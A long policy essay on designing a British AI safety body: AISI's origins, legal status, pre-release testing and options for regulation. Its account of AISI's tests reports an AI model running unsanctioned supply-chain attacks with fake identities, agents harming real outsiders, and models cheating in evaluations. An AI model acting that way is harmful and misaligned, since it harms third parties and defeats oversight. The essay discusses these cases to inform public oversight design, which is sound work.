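# Designing a government AI safety body: independence, legal powers and its relationship to the prime minister's AI office

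## What government AI safety bodies are and what they can do today

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems, researches their risks and advises the state. It usually has no power to compel anyone. The United Kingdom opened the first in November 2023, the United States founded one at about the same time, and Canada and Australia have since set up their own. Most of their work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

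Governments wanted such bodies because they could not check what the companies told them. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British body's founding paper, noted that most tests of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies and that nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also require secret knowledge that often only governments have, such as what would count as useful help with a weapon.

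The British body has been called the AI Security Institute (AISI) since February 2025. In 2026 the government moved it into the prime minister's own department, the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC), while two parliamentary committees called for a regulator with legal powers.

### From taskforce to institute

AISI began in April 2023 as the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, which *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) described as a government start-up. It aimed to build the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models. It had no models to evaluate until May, when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), he got each of them to agree to let British officials test their latest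 models before release.

In June Sunak announced the deal as "early or priority access", before anyone had settled what that meant. Officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, which are a company's most valuable property. The companies refused. Officials then realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and decided that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than getting the weights. They dropped the request and privately conceded that they should never have made it.

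That left the models on the companies' own computers, where staff could in principle watch the government's questions and adjust a model to pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed to type in unclassified stand-ins instead of anything classified. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that a tester can ask about a harmless virus, because a model that can design advanced experiments with it can do the same with a dangerous one.

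The unit became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023, and at the Bletchley Park summit in November the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute. The institute took over the taskforce's testing and safety research. Its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), kept the work of finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's AI capabilities, as Markson reported. From the start, the people who tested AI and those who promoted it worked in separate units under one minister.

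The founding paper gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise "from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The institute was to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public on a voluntary basis.

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in 2024, announced the institute's change of name from "Safety" to "Security" at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to parliament, Kyle (2025) said the reason was that the institute worked on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said others in his department would deal with freedom of speech and bias. He said the new name better described "the priorities they have always focussed on". This is hard to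 reconcile with the founding paper, which listed biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy among the institute's early subjects for testing. The remit had narrowed, but it still included the danger of people losing control of AI systems.

In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, and that he had set up a new team there to work on criminal misuse. He didn't need a vote in parliament for either step, because no act defined what the institute was for.

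### How a voluntary pre-release test works

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model up to then, on 3 September 2026. AISI had tested it beforehand, although no British law required the testing. AISI tests a model before release when the provider agrees, the provider being the company that develops the model or puts it on the market under its own name.

The provider also decides how much model access an outside tester gets, which can range from an ordinary account to internal versions, safeguards and records. AISI had much more access to Astra than a customer has. It ran the model with the filters that block cyberattacks switched off, and it could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

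AISI built a new test for Astra, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In several earlier incidents, AI systems asked only to complete a cybersecurity exercise had attacked real outsiders. Some of these were supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people's programs rely on. To test whether Astra would also attack outsiders, AISI gave it a hard exercise that previous attempts had failed to solve and made internet access appear to be on by accident. Other language models simulated everything Astra interacted with, so it could do no real damage.

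In 60 of 499 runs, about 12 per cent, Astra went after targets outside the exercise. It wrote malicious code for an open-source project, created fake identities to deceive the developers, and made honest contributions first to win their trust. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out the internet more explicitly, it did so in only 2 of 500 runs. In a separate test, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

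The 12 per cent is hard to interpret because Astra often remarked in its reasoning that the setting might be a simulation, and AISI could not yet tell how much this suspicion affected its behaviour. A model that attacks only what it correctly takes to be fake is much less dangerous than the figure suggests. But AISI pointed out that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated, and then gone ahead.

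The public learned of this in two stages. On the day of release, OpenAI published a summary in the system card, the document in which a provider describes a model's tests and safeguards. The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own account, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), 25 days later with a full technical report. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) cites a rate from that material more than twice as high as the one in the system card. Different test settings may well explain the gap, but readers on release day had only the lower figures.

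The two organisations' findings also differed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, described Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a replay of some 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, the company's monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and the older model 73 times. But AI Security Institute (AISI) staff found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Both results can be true, since everyday coding differs from an exercise designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. AISI had no vote on the launch. OpenAI's leadership weighed the findings and judged the safeguards sufficient after advice from the company's own safety group.

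Time is the other thing a provider controls. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, sets out three depths of testing:

- Automated tests take a few days to run, and one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- If they turn up something surprising, specialists spend a further one to two weeks probing the model by hand.
- The most thorough work takes several weeks. It includes full attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, and sometimes trials that compare people working with and without the model.

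Apollo Research, a non-government tester, had access to Astra for three days and could see the model's reasoning on two of them. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, partly because the testing period was so short and partly because Astra so often mentioned that it was being tested.

### Where AISI stands in law

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a government department. Its website still calls it a directorate of DSIT, which is an internal division with no legal existence of its own, and the move to OPMC changed which department it sits in. A statutory body, by contrast, gets its existence, functions and powers from an act of parliament, so ministers alone cannot abolish or redefine it.

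AISI is also not a regulator, a public body with legal authority to make others follow rules, such as by demanding documents, inspecting premises, issuing fines or banning a product. The founding paper explicitly ruled that out and added that the institute would not be responsible for release decisions. AISI therefore cannot make a provider hand over a model. It also lacks what lawyers might call a stop power, the authority to delay, restrict or halt the training, release or use of an AI system. It has no such powers over deployers either, which are the banks, hospitals, councils and other organisations that use AI systems in their own work.

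The AI Security Institute (AISI) also does not certify models as safe. Its staff wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for certification, and Irving told TIME that tests of this kind can find dangers but cannot confidently rule them all out. An act of parliament could give AISI the legal authority to certify models, but it would not resolve this scientific problem.

People who argue about AISI's independence often mean different things by the word. The 2023 promise of evaluations "independent of commercial pressures" was about independence from companies. Independence from ministers is separate and takes two forms. Formal independence is protection written into law, such as fixed terms of office and limits on dismissal. A directorate has almost none. Practical independence is how free a body's decisions are from pressure. A body can have a fair amount of it without a statute, and having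 a statute doesn't guarantee it.

### What such a body has to be able to do

Whatever its legal status, a safety body must be able to obtain the facts, judge them competently, report its findings, and get something changed if it is to be effective. It needs all four abilities, and AISI's short history includes an example for each.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners on 1 September 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, says the company declined to submit the model to AISI although it had given similar American organisations access. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Its expertise and freedom to publish did not help, because it had no model to examine. The US government had at some point asked American developers not to share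 new models with AISI before release. In October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the government had dropped the request. Developers may now cooperate again, but they are still free to decline.

Competence failed in a different way that summer, when AISI had the models it needed but did not keep one of its own tests under control. During a routine cyber evaluation with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed this itself in its *Incident Report* (August 2026) and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring, reworked its test designs and was able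 to resume most of the work. Tests can also give misleading results without an obvious incident. In July, AISI researchers had reported cheating by models in every one of their cyber capability evaluations, and a score obtained by cheating does not measure the skill being tested.

A safety body may also keep its test results secret. AISI tested Google's Gemini Ultra before launch, but the public found out only in January 2025, when three people with knowledge of the matter told TIME. Two of them said the test had revealed no significant new risk, but outsiders could not have known at the time whether officials were withholding a bad result. AISI often withheld its results in those years and would not say whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property.

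Of the things a safety body can do, getting something changed is the hardest to show. In late 2024 AISI and its American counterpart reported that users could "routinely" get round the safeguards in a version of Claude. The two bodies had the access and skill to test the model and could publish their findings, but they could not require a repair. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes AISI's findings as strengthening safeguards in partnership with developers. There is no reason to doubt this, but such repairs depend on the company's agreement.

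### Three disputes about design

The oldest argument about such a body is how independent of ministers it should be. Closeness has helped: a prime minister's personal request secured access to the AI companies in 2023, and the AI Security Institute still lists backing from No. 10 among its assets. But a minister who backs a body can also change its remit in a speech, as Kyle did, and any government that hopes AI companies will invest in Britain has a motive to prefer findings that attract little attention. Much depends on whether a body can keep the prime minister's support once the prime minister no longer controls it.

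People also disagree, along different lines, about legal powers. Irving told TIME that it is hard to avoid wanting to stay on good terms with the companies "if you're in a purely voluntary regime", and a legal duty to share models would remove some of that pressure. Such a duty would also have formally covered Mythos 5.1. But it might have had limited reach, because most frontier providers are American and Britain has little jurisdiction over them. In 2026, it would have put them between a foreign statute and a request from their own government. Under compulsion, AISI might also lose things that companies now volunteer and that would be hard to list in a statute in advance.

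The newest dispute concerns the AI Taskforce, the prime minister's AI unit, which the government announced in July 2026 to direct and carry out its AI strategy. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser, and its vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also the Taskforce's security adviser. A worrying test result can therefore reach the centre of government within hours, but the people who receive it are responsible for making the AI strategy succeed and may have reasons to want the result softened or delayed. In 2023 a technology secretary oversaw both the testing and the promotion of AI. Since the 2026 reorganisation, the prime minister's own department has housed the Taskforce and been responsible for AISI.

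## Choosing the body's job: testing, advising or regulating

AISI tests models and advises ministers, but nobody in Britain has the job of making AI companies act on what it finds. A government could fill this gap in three main ways. It could create a single body that tests, advises and enforces. It could keep AISI as it is and set up a separate regulator beside it. Or it could rely on existing regulators, such as those for data protection and communications, and put a coordinator above them. All three designs have supporters at Westminster, and much of the disagreement is about whether companies would stop being open with testers who could also punish them.

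### What the two committees want

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, looked mainly at people harmed by the everyday use of AI, such as workers whom software flags for discipline without good cause. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, the committee concluded that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often weaker and worse placed to prevent harm. It called for an AI Bill and a new regulator.

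The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), a summary of the committee's report, describes a single, independent, statutory oversight body. People worried about a use of AI would take their concerns to it. It would monitor harms and risks across the economy, write codes of practice, set transparency requirements and punish wrongdoing. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, also wants it to "set policy".

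The rules it would enforce include heavier duties for riskier systems, prior approval for any system that poses a high risk to human rights, and power to pull systems off the market, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). The committee would ban some uses outright, including software that infers people's emotions. It would also prohibit developing very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including by evading human control.

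Prior approval would make testing part of the regulator's work, because a system has to be examined before it can be approved. The committee complained that existing regulators can't test systems before release, and that AISI, which can when companies agree, has no statutory power. The committee's proposed regulator would therefore need either its own testers or guaranteed access to AISI's. It would also need an unusual range of skills, because judging whether recruitment software treats applicants fairly takes very different expertise from judging whether a frontier model would sabotage its overseers.

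The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee instead began with frontier AI. In a single October session, it heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then from four large AI companies, then from AISI and senior officials (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee, which published its report *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026, wants a regulator separate from AISI.

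The committee argued that voluntary cooperation and access to talent made AISI's success possible, and that the government must protect both. But cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when the company and the state disagree about a model's safety. Mythos 5.1 illustrates the problem with access, and OpenAI's sole say over the launch of GPT-6 Astra shows what could happen in such a disagreement.

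The committee found ten gaps in British arrangements, and they do not all call for the same kind of body:

- A tester could fill two of them, the lack of guaranteed model access and the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims, if the law gave it a right of entry.
- Five need someone who can give orders. They concern controls on training and on use inside the company, safety evidence before release, incident reporting, power to restrict or halt a system, and safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.
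- Liability and protection for whistleblowers are largely matters for legislation and the courts.
- The remaining gap is that nobody has defined which harms and risks are acceptable. The committee wants the government to decide this and answer to parliament for it.

The two committees disagree on that last point. Sobel's regulator would set policy, while the business committee would have both AISI and the regulator apply a standard chosen by politicians. The business committee's version seems better to me, because engineers can estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon but have no special authority to decide how much of that risk the public should bear.

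ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed the most direct form of the single body, in which AISI itself would become the regulator, with authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. This would save years of recruitment but risk the cooperation that the business committee wants to protect.

### A coordinator above the existing regulators

At least 13 British regulators already have a remit that touches AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). In February 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned three of them: Ofcom, which regulates communications; the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law; and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC). The transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), includes an exchange on whether they wanted another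 regulator alongside them.

Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI to the medicines industry, which is big and does a great deal of good but can also do a great deal of damage. She said no developed country would go without a medicines regulator. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom replied that the answer depends on whether AI is more like electricity, in which case the state should regulate it through the sectors where it has its effects, or more like a drug, in which case it may need its own regulator. He did not choose between the two, but said Ofcom would want any coordinating body to delegate to it wherever Ofcom had the expertise. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, wanted the government to fund the existing regulators and help them work together first, and then deal with any remaining gaps.

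These organisations mildly preferred coordination to a new regulator, which would have taken over some of their responsibilities. Stephenson's examples are better evidence than that preference. HM Revenue and Customs had used an automated system to find people who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country, and in 63 per cent of the cases they had not permanently left. Some had flown out and come home over the Irish land border, where the travel data did not record their return. Testing a frontier model would not have caught this error, because finding it required knowledge of the benefit, the data and the border.

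The same evidence shows the limits of coordination. Chakrabarti asked whether any of the three could refuse approval to a new AI product. Stephenson said the EHRC could not, and William Malcolm of the ICO said that companies must consult his office about high-risk uses of personal data but that it has no veto. Breeze said that Ofcom's powers apply to particular uses of AI in its own sectors, and that some chatbots had proved to be at the edge of its remit or outside it. A coordinator can find these gaps but cannot close them by lending one regulator's powers to another, so if no regulator can stop a frontier model's release, coordination will not create that power.

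In *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes argues for a statutory AI Authority that would coordinate regulators, identify gaps and monitor system-wide risks. The precedent is discouraging. In 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises on ethics in government, rejected a dedicated AI regulator because, as Legal Futures reported, it would inevitably overlap with existing ones. The committee preferred an assurance body to spot gaps and advise regulators. *Lord Evans to Minister for AI* repeats the recommendation and names the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as the candidate. The centre was to get an independent statutory footing but never did, and in 2024 the government renamed it and kept it as a unit of the technology department.

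### The government's answer so far

Ministers have wavered on whether to legislate. The King's Speech of July 2024 promised requirements for the developers of the most powerful models. In January 2025 the government agreed with MPs that AI needed its own legislation and said a consultation would follow shortly, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). But when an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, Feryal Clark, a junior minister in Kyle's department, returned to the older policy that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use.

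Andy Burnham's government has not yet committed to an approach. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote to the business committee on 23 September 2026 that the government was examining how existing institutions needed to respond and was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). Two weeks later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

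The government was due to reply to the human rights committee within two months, by mid-November. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed without any commitments. The business committee's report is more recent, and the government's formal reply would be due in January 2027 on the usual two-month timetable.

Burnham did respond to part of it in person, when he gave a committee of MPs four principles for AI safety on 30 November. Liam Byrne, a member of that committee who also chairs the business committee, published a transcript. Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, records the principles as human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification of how developers manage risk, and the use of AI for good. Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside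 the AI companies. In setting out the principles, he did not say who would employ the experts or what would happen if they found a risk that a company declined to fix. AISI could do the verifying under its present terms if every company agreed to it, but somebody would need legal powers if one refused.

At the same hearing, Burnham gave an example of AISI's advisory work when he read out parts of a letter it had sent him the day before. The letter warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, and he promised to publish it that afternoon. Testing and advising fit together easily because the quality of such advice depends on how well the adviser knows the newest models, but enforcement is much harder to add.

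### Would enforcement powers ruin a tester?

The case for keeping enforcement away from AISI has five steps:

1. A tester needs things that only the company can supply, such as an unreleased model, a version with its filters off, and engineers who will explain an odd result.
2. Companies supply these things voluntarily, because they learn from the findings and risk little by sharing.
3. If the tester could also fine a company or block a release, it could use whatever the company shared against it.
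4. Companies would then share only what the law required.
5. The law cannot require everything useful, because nobody can list it all in advance and most of the companies are foreign.

It follows that a tester with enforcement powers would learn less than one without them.

I agree that AISI needs the companies' help, since it could not have run its supply-chain test on Astra as it did from an ordinary customer account. But the companies don't always volunteer that help. As early as 2024, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Commons science committee reported that AISI had been unable to get access to some developers' models before release. In May 2026 a minister praised AISI in parliament as one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before deployment (Westminster Brief). Less than four months later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first involving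 AISI. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) rates AISI's record very highly but describes its way of working as under threat because it depends on goodwill. So the cooperation that enforcement might destroy is already patchy.

The argument that companies would share less with a body that could punish them needs amending. Their lawyers worry about how the information might be used, and it matters little whether the person using it works for AISI or a separate regulator. If AISI passed everything it learned to a regulator, companies would have the same reason to withhold information as if AISI had the powers itself. A single body could instead have a binding rule that its enforcement staff may not use what companies volunteer to its testers. Companies would find such a rule easier to trust if the testers and enforcers worked for separate organisations,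 but separation without the rule would give them very little protection.

The ICO's experience also provides some evidence against the prediction that companies share only what they must with a body that can punish them. The ICO has enforcement powers, and for five years it has also run a "sandbox", a scheme in which companies bring it unfinished products and get advice on how to comply with the law. Malcolm told the human rights committee that this sort of early engagement was among the most effective things his office did, though he was describing his own organisation's programme. Companies join the sandbox for legal reassurance, and they have less reason to welcome AISI, which looks for reasons to worry about a launch. Still, the sandbox shows that a regulator can attract voluntary disclosure if it offers something in return.

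Foreign companies are the hardest problem. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that companies based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Breeze was more hopeful about large technology companies, because having staff, buildings and customers in Britain gives them reasons to comply, but he thought small foreign operators were harder to reach. A British law can probably govern what a large American company sells in Britain, but it will have more trouble getting the company's engineers in San Francisco to keep cooperating.

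The part of the argument that still holds is a reason to protect the information that companies volunteer. It does not show that there should be no enforcement, and it does not alone settle whether separate organisations should handle testing and enforcement.

### How aviation separates the jobs

Civil aviation has separated investigation from regulation for decades. In Britain the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) finds out why aircraft crash, and the Civil Aviation Authority licenses airlines and enforces the rules. International standards require an investigating authority to be independent of the aviation regulator, and they define the sole purpose of an investigation as preventing further accidents, not apportioning blame.

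The AAIB, though, can compel cooperation. Its inspectors can enter a site, take away wreckage and require witnesses to answer questions, but they can't punish anyone or ground an airline. Aviation separates the power to investigate from the power to penalise. The usual choice put to AI policymakers, between a friendly tester without powers and a regulator with them, combines the two. AISI could have a legal right to see models without having any say over fines.

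The law also protects what witnesses tell the investigators. After a vintage jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015, killing eleven people, Sussex Police asked the High Court for material that the AAIB held. The court ordered the release of film from cameras in the cockpit but refused to release the pilot's statements to investigators, because people would speak less frankly in future if the police could obtain such statements. A similar rule for AI might let a regulator use a test result that it could reproduce itself, but not an engineer's candid explanation of what went wrong.

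Aviation also shows how slowly a regulator can act on an investigator's recommendations. Under rules that Britain took over from the European Union, anyone who receives a safety recommendation from the AAIB has 90 days to say what they will do about it, or why they will do nothing. In the United States, after a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in July 1996, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that December that the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, act to reduce flammable vapour in tanks. The regulator issued its final rule in July 2008, more than 11 years later.

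Air accident investigation is a good model for investigating AI incidents but a rather poor one for testing models before launch. Investigators usually arrive after a crash that everyone knows about, while AISI does much of its work in the days or weeks before a release, when ninety days would be too long. If an aircraft needs approval before it flies, the regulator handles it, not the accident investigator.

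### How France merged its nuclear experts with its regulator

France, by contrast, separated expert assessment from regulation for about two decades. An institute with about 1,700 staff, the IRSN, assessed the safety of nuclear plants, and a regulator with about 500, the ASN, made the decisions. The institute published its opinions, so outsiders could see when the regulator departed from the institute's advice.

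In February 2023 the government announced that it would merge the two. It was planning new reactors and wanted quicker decisions, with less back-and-forth between two organisations over the same file. Staff at the institute went on strike. Opponents feared that experts who worked for the decision-maker would shape their findings to suit the decision, and that the public would no longer hear about disagreements. The National Assembly voted in March 2023 to keep the bodies apart, but parliament gave final approval to a merger law in April 2024, and the combined authority, the ASNR, began work in January 2025. The law tries to address these concerns by separating the people responsible for an expert assessment from those who prepare the decision.

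The years before the merger are better evidence about cooperation than the short time since. The institute's experts got the detailed technical files they needed from EDF, the company that runs the plants, even though the institute's opinions fed straight into the regulator's decisions about reactors. But EDF could not move its reactors to another country or refuse to deal with the French state, whereas an AI company can launch elsewhere first or leave Britain out of its early testing.

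The merged body has operated for less than two years, which is too short to judge its effect on safety because accidents are rare. The merger shows that a government can put testers and enforcers in one organisation while trying to keep their judgements separate. But France had the advantage of combining two mature organisations with settled methods. If Britain turned AISI into a regulator, it would be adding a second kind of work to an institute that is only three years old.

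### What each design costs

AI experts are scarce, and the designs differ in how many teams of them they need. A single body needs one team that understands frontier models. A separate regulator needs a second team, smaller than AISI's but good enough to follow AISI's findings and defend an order in court. The regulator and AISI would recruit from the same small pool at public-sector salaries. Coordination spreads the demand for experts across a dozen or more organisations. Ofcom told the human rights committee that it already had around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. The EHRC, whose budget had long been frozen, was short of capacity for work it already had the powers to do.

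Handovers are slowest under a coordinator, because it must first work out which body is responsible. Handovers between AISI and a separate regulator could be fast, but only if the law specified what AISI must pass on, in what form, and how many days the regulator had to answer. A tester who finds two days before a planned launch that a model attacks outsiders needs to know whom to contact.

Each design weakens accountability in a different way. With two bodies, AISI can say after a disaster that it gave a warning, and the regulator can say that the warning was too vague to act on. A single body has nobody else to blame, which is an advantage, but once it has approved a model it has a motive not to look hard for faults in it. Coordination can be the most confusing design for the public. Stephenson described an Uber Eats driver who couldn't log on to work because facial recognition software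 failed to recognise him. His only clear route to a remedy was a court case, which he couldn't have afforded without the EHRC's support. A single place to take complaints would have helped him, and that part of the human rights committee's proposal is worth having whoever tests frontier models.

Some people would put off the choice. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepts that a frontier AI regulator may eventually be needed, and describes a debate over whether to create one soon or to wait because safety standards and the science behind them are still developing. Waiting has a drawback too, because a new regulator would take time to recruit staff and would be of little use in its first months.

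For Britain as it stands, I lean slightly towards the business committee's separation of testing from regulation for frontier models, with existing regulators keeping most everyday uses of AI. AISI already exists and companies mostly still deal with it, so its testing would continue if a separate regulator failed in its early years. But if the regulator could not hire enough people to understand AISI's findings, a single body with a strong internal wall between testing and regulation would be better.

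| Function | Single body | AISI plus a separate regulator | Coordinator above existing regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models | Its own testers | AISI | AISI, by agreement with companies |
| Advise ministers | The same body | AISI on risks, the regulator on rules | The coordinator on gaps, AISI on risks |
| Decide how much risk is acceptable | Parliament sets the bans, the body sets detailed policy | Government, answerable to parliament | Each regulator, within its own statute |
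| Approve high-risk systems | The same body | The regulator, using AISI's findings | Nobody, unless parliament adds a power |
| Investigate incidents | The same body, which may have approved the system | AISI finds causes, the regulator handles breaches | Whichever regulator covers the sector |
| Order changes and impose penalties | The same body | The regulator | Existing regulators, within their remits |
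| Take complaints from the public | One point of contact | The regulator | The coordinator passes them on |
| Duplicated expertise | Least | Two teams of frontier specialists | A team in each regulator |
| Speed of handover | Fast, inside one organisation | Depends on deadlines in law | Slowest |
| Where responsibility blurs | Testers may defend their own body's approvals | Each body can blame the other | Cases can fall between remits |

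## Choosing a legal form and its distance from ministers

Whatever job a government gives its AI body, it must also choose the body's legal form, which determines who appoints the head, employs the staff, sets the budget and may give orders, and how hard the body is to close. Five forms cover most of the options in Britain, ranging from a team that a minister can move by announcement to an office that no minister can instruct.

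### Five British forms

A unit inside a department is the form closest to ministers. The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, has no legal existence apart from its department. It moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in 2024, and then to the culture department under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Neither move needed an act of parliament.

An executive agency, such as the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA), is also legally part of its department, but it has its own chief executive, its own accounts and a published framework document that separates the minister's decisions from the chief executive's. Ministers usually stay out of an agency's daily work, though no law requires them to. In August 2020, during the pandemic, the health secretary announced the end of Public Health England, an executive agency. It closed about 13 months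 later, again without an act of Parliament.

A non-ministerial department is a government department with no minister in charge. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews company mergers, is one. Its staff are civil servants, but a 2013 act defines its functions and parliament votes its money separately. The business secretary appoints its chair and can send it a "strategic steer", which it considers but doesn't have to follow. A government needs new legislation to change how the CMA decides cases. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a planned bill that would give the CMA's board a role in merger decisions that an independent panel now leads.

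A statutory arm's-length body usually employs its own staff outside the civil service, and can own property and go to court in its own name. This legal form does not guarantee much distance from ministers. The Environment Agency is a statutory body, but the Environment Act 1995 lets ministers give it directions, which are legal instructions it must follow, about any of its functions. Ofcom's statute allows directions only for listed purposes, such as national security. The clause on directions is therefore a better guide to a body's independence than a clause that calls it independent.

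The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, answers to parliament. Its head is an officer of the House of Commons, a commission of MPs examines its budget, and no minister can tell it what to investigate or conclude.

| Form and example | Who appoints the head | Who employs the staff | Who sets the budget | Who may give orders | What abolition takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in a department (Government Digital Service) | The department | The civil service | The department | Ministers and senior officials | A minister's decision |
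| Executive agency (DVLA) | The department | The civil service | The department | Ministers, usually through targets | A minister's decision |
| Non-ministerial department (CMA) | A minister appoints the chair | The civil service | The Treasury and parliament | Ministers, only where an act allows | An act, if an act created it |
| Statutory arm's-length body (Environment Agency) | A minister appoints the chair | Usually the body itself | The department, plus any fees | Ministers, as far as its act allows | An act |
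| Body answering to parliament (National Audit Office) | The Crown, after a Commons vote | The body itself | A commission of MPs and the Commons | Nobody, on its audit judgements | An act |

The last column matters because it affects how quickly a government can close the body. In August 2010 the government announced that it would abolish the Audit Commission, a statutory body that oversaw the auditing of English councils. Abolition required an act of Parliament, and the commission did not close until March 2015. A government with a majority can eventually pass such an act, but opponents get votes in both Houses and several years to change minds.

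The Cabinet Office applies the term "arm's-length body" to executive agencies as well as statutory bodies, so a minister who promises to put a body at arm's length has not necessarily promised an Act of Parliament.

### Where the existing AI bodies sit

AISI is a unit within a government department, which is as close to ministers as a body can be. In the 2023 founding paper, the UK government called AISI "a new institution established for the long-term" and promised to maintain its funding at the 2024–25 level every year for the rest of the decade, provided AISI could show a continuing need. Such a promise is not binding, and by January 2025 a different government was saying it would confirm AISI's funding through ordinary spending reviews.

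The July 2026 reorganisation broke up DSIT and moved AISI. It also created a OneGov Delivery Agency to run the Government Car Service, civil service pensions and security vetting "at arm's length", which puts those services further from ministers than AISI is.

The American body is in a similar position. The United States announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency of the Department of Commerce. NIST was created by an act of Congress in 1901, but the institute was set up without one. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to guard against foreign governments' regulation of American technology. Peter Kyle had taken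 "Safety" out of the British institute's name four months earlier, and neither change required legislation.

The European Union's AI Office has far more power but hardly any more distance from the executive. The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the office by its own decision of 24 January 2024, as part of the Commission department that handles digital policy. The EU's AI Act then gave the Commission authority over providers of general-purpose models, including, since August 2026, the power to fine them. The AI Office carries out this work, but it is not legally separate from the Commission, and the act states that any reference to the office means the Commission.

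Japan and South Korea chose hosts outside their ministries. Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency with its own legal personality. This gives the institute some distance from ministers without a statute of its own, although the economy ministry appoints the agency's president and sets its medium-term goals. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics laboratory. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides only that the science minister "may" operate such an institute, so the institute has a clear legal basis but almost no protection from a minister who does not want to operate it.

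None of the five began as a separate statutory body. Governments wanted them quickly, so they built them inside organisations that already had staff, buildings and bank accounts. Only Britain explicitly promised to put its institute on a statutory footing later.

### How the British promise lapsed

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies building the most powerful models. By the King's Speech that July, the government was more tentative, saying it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

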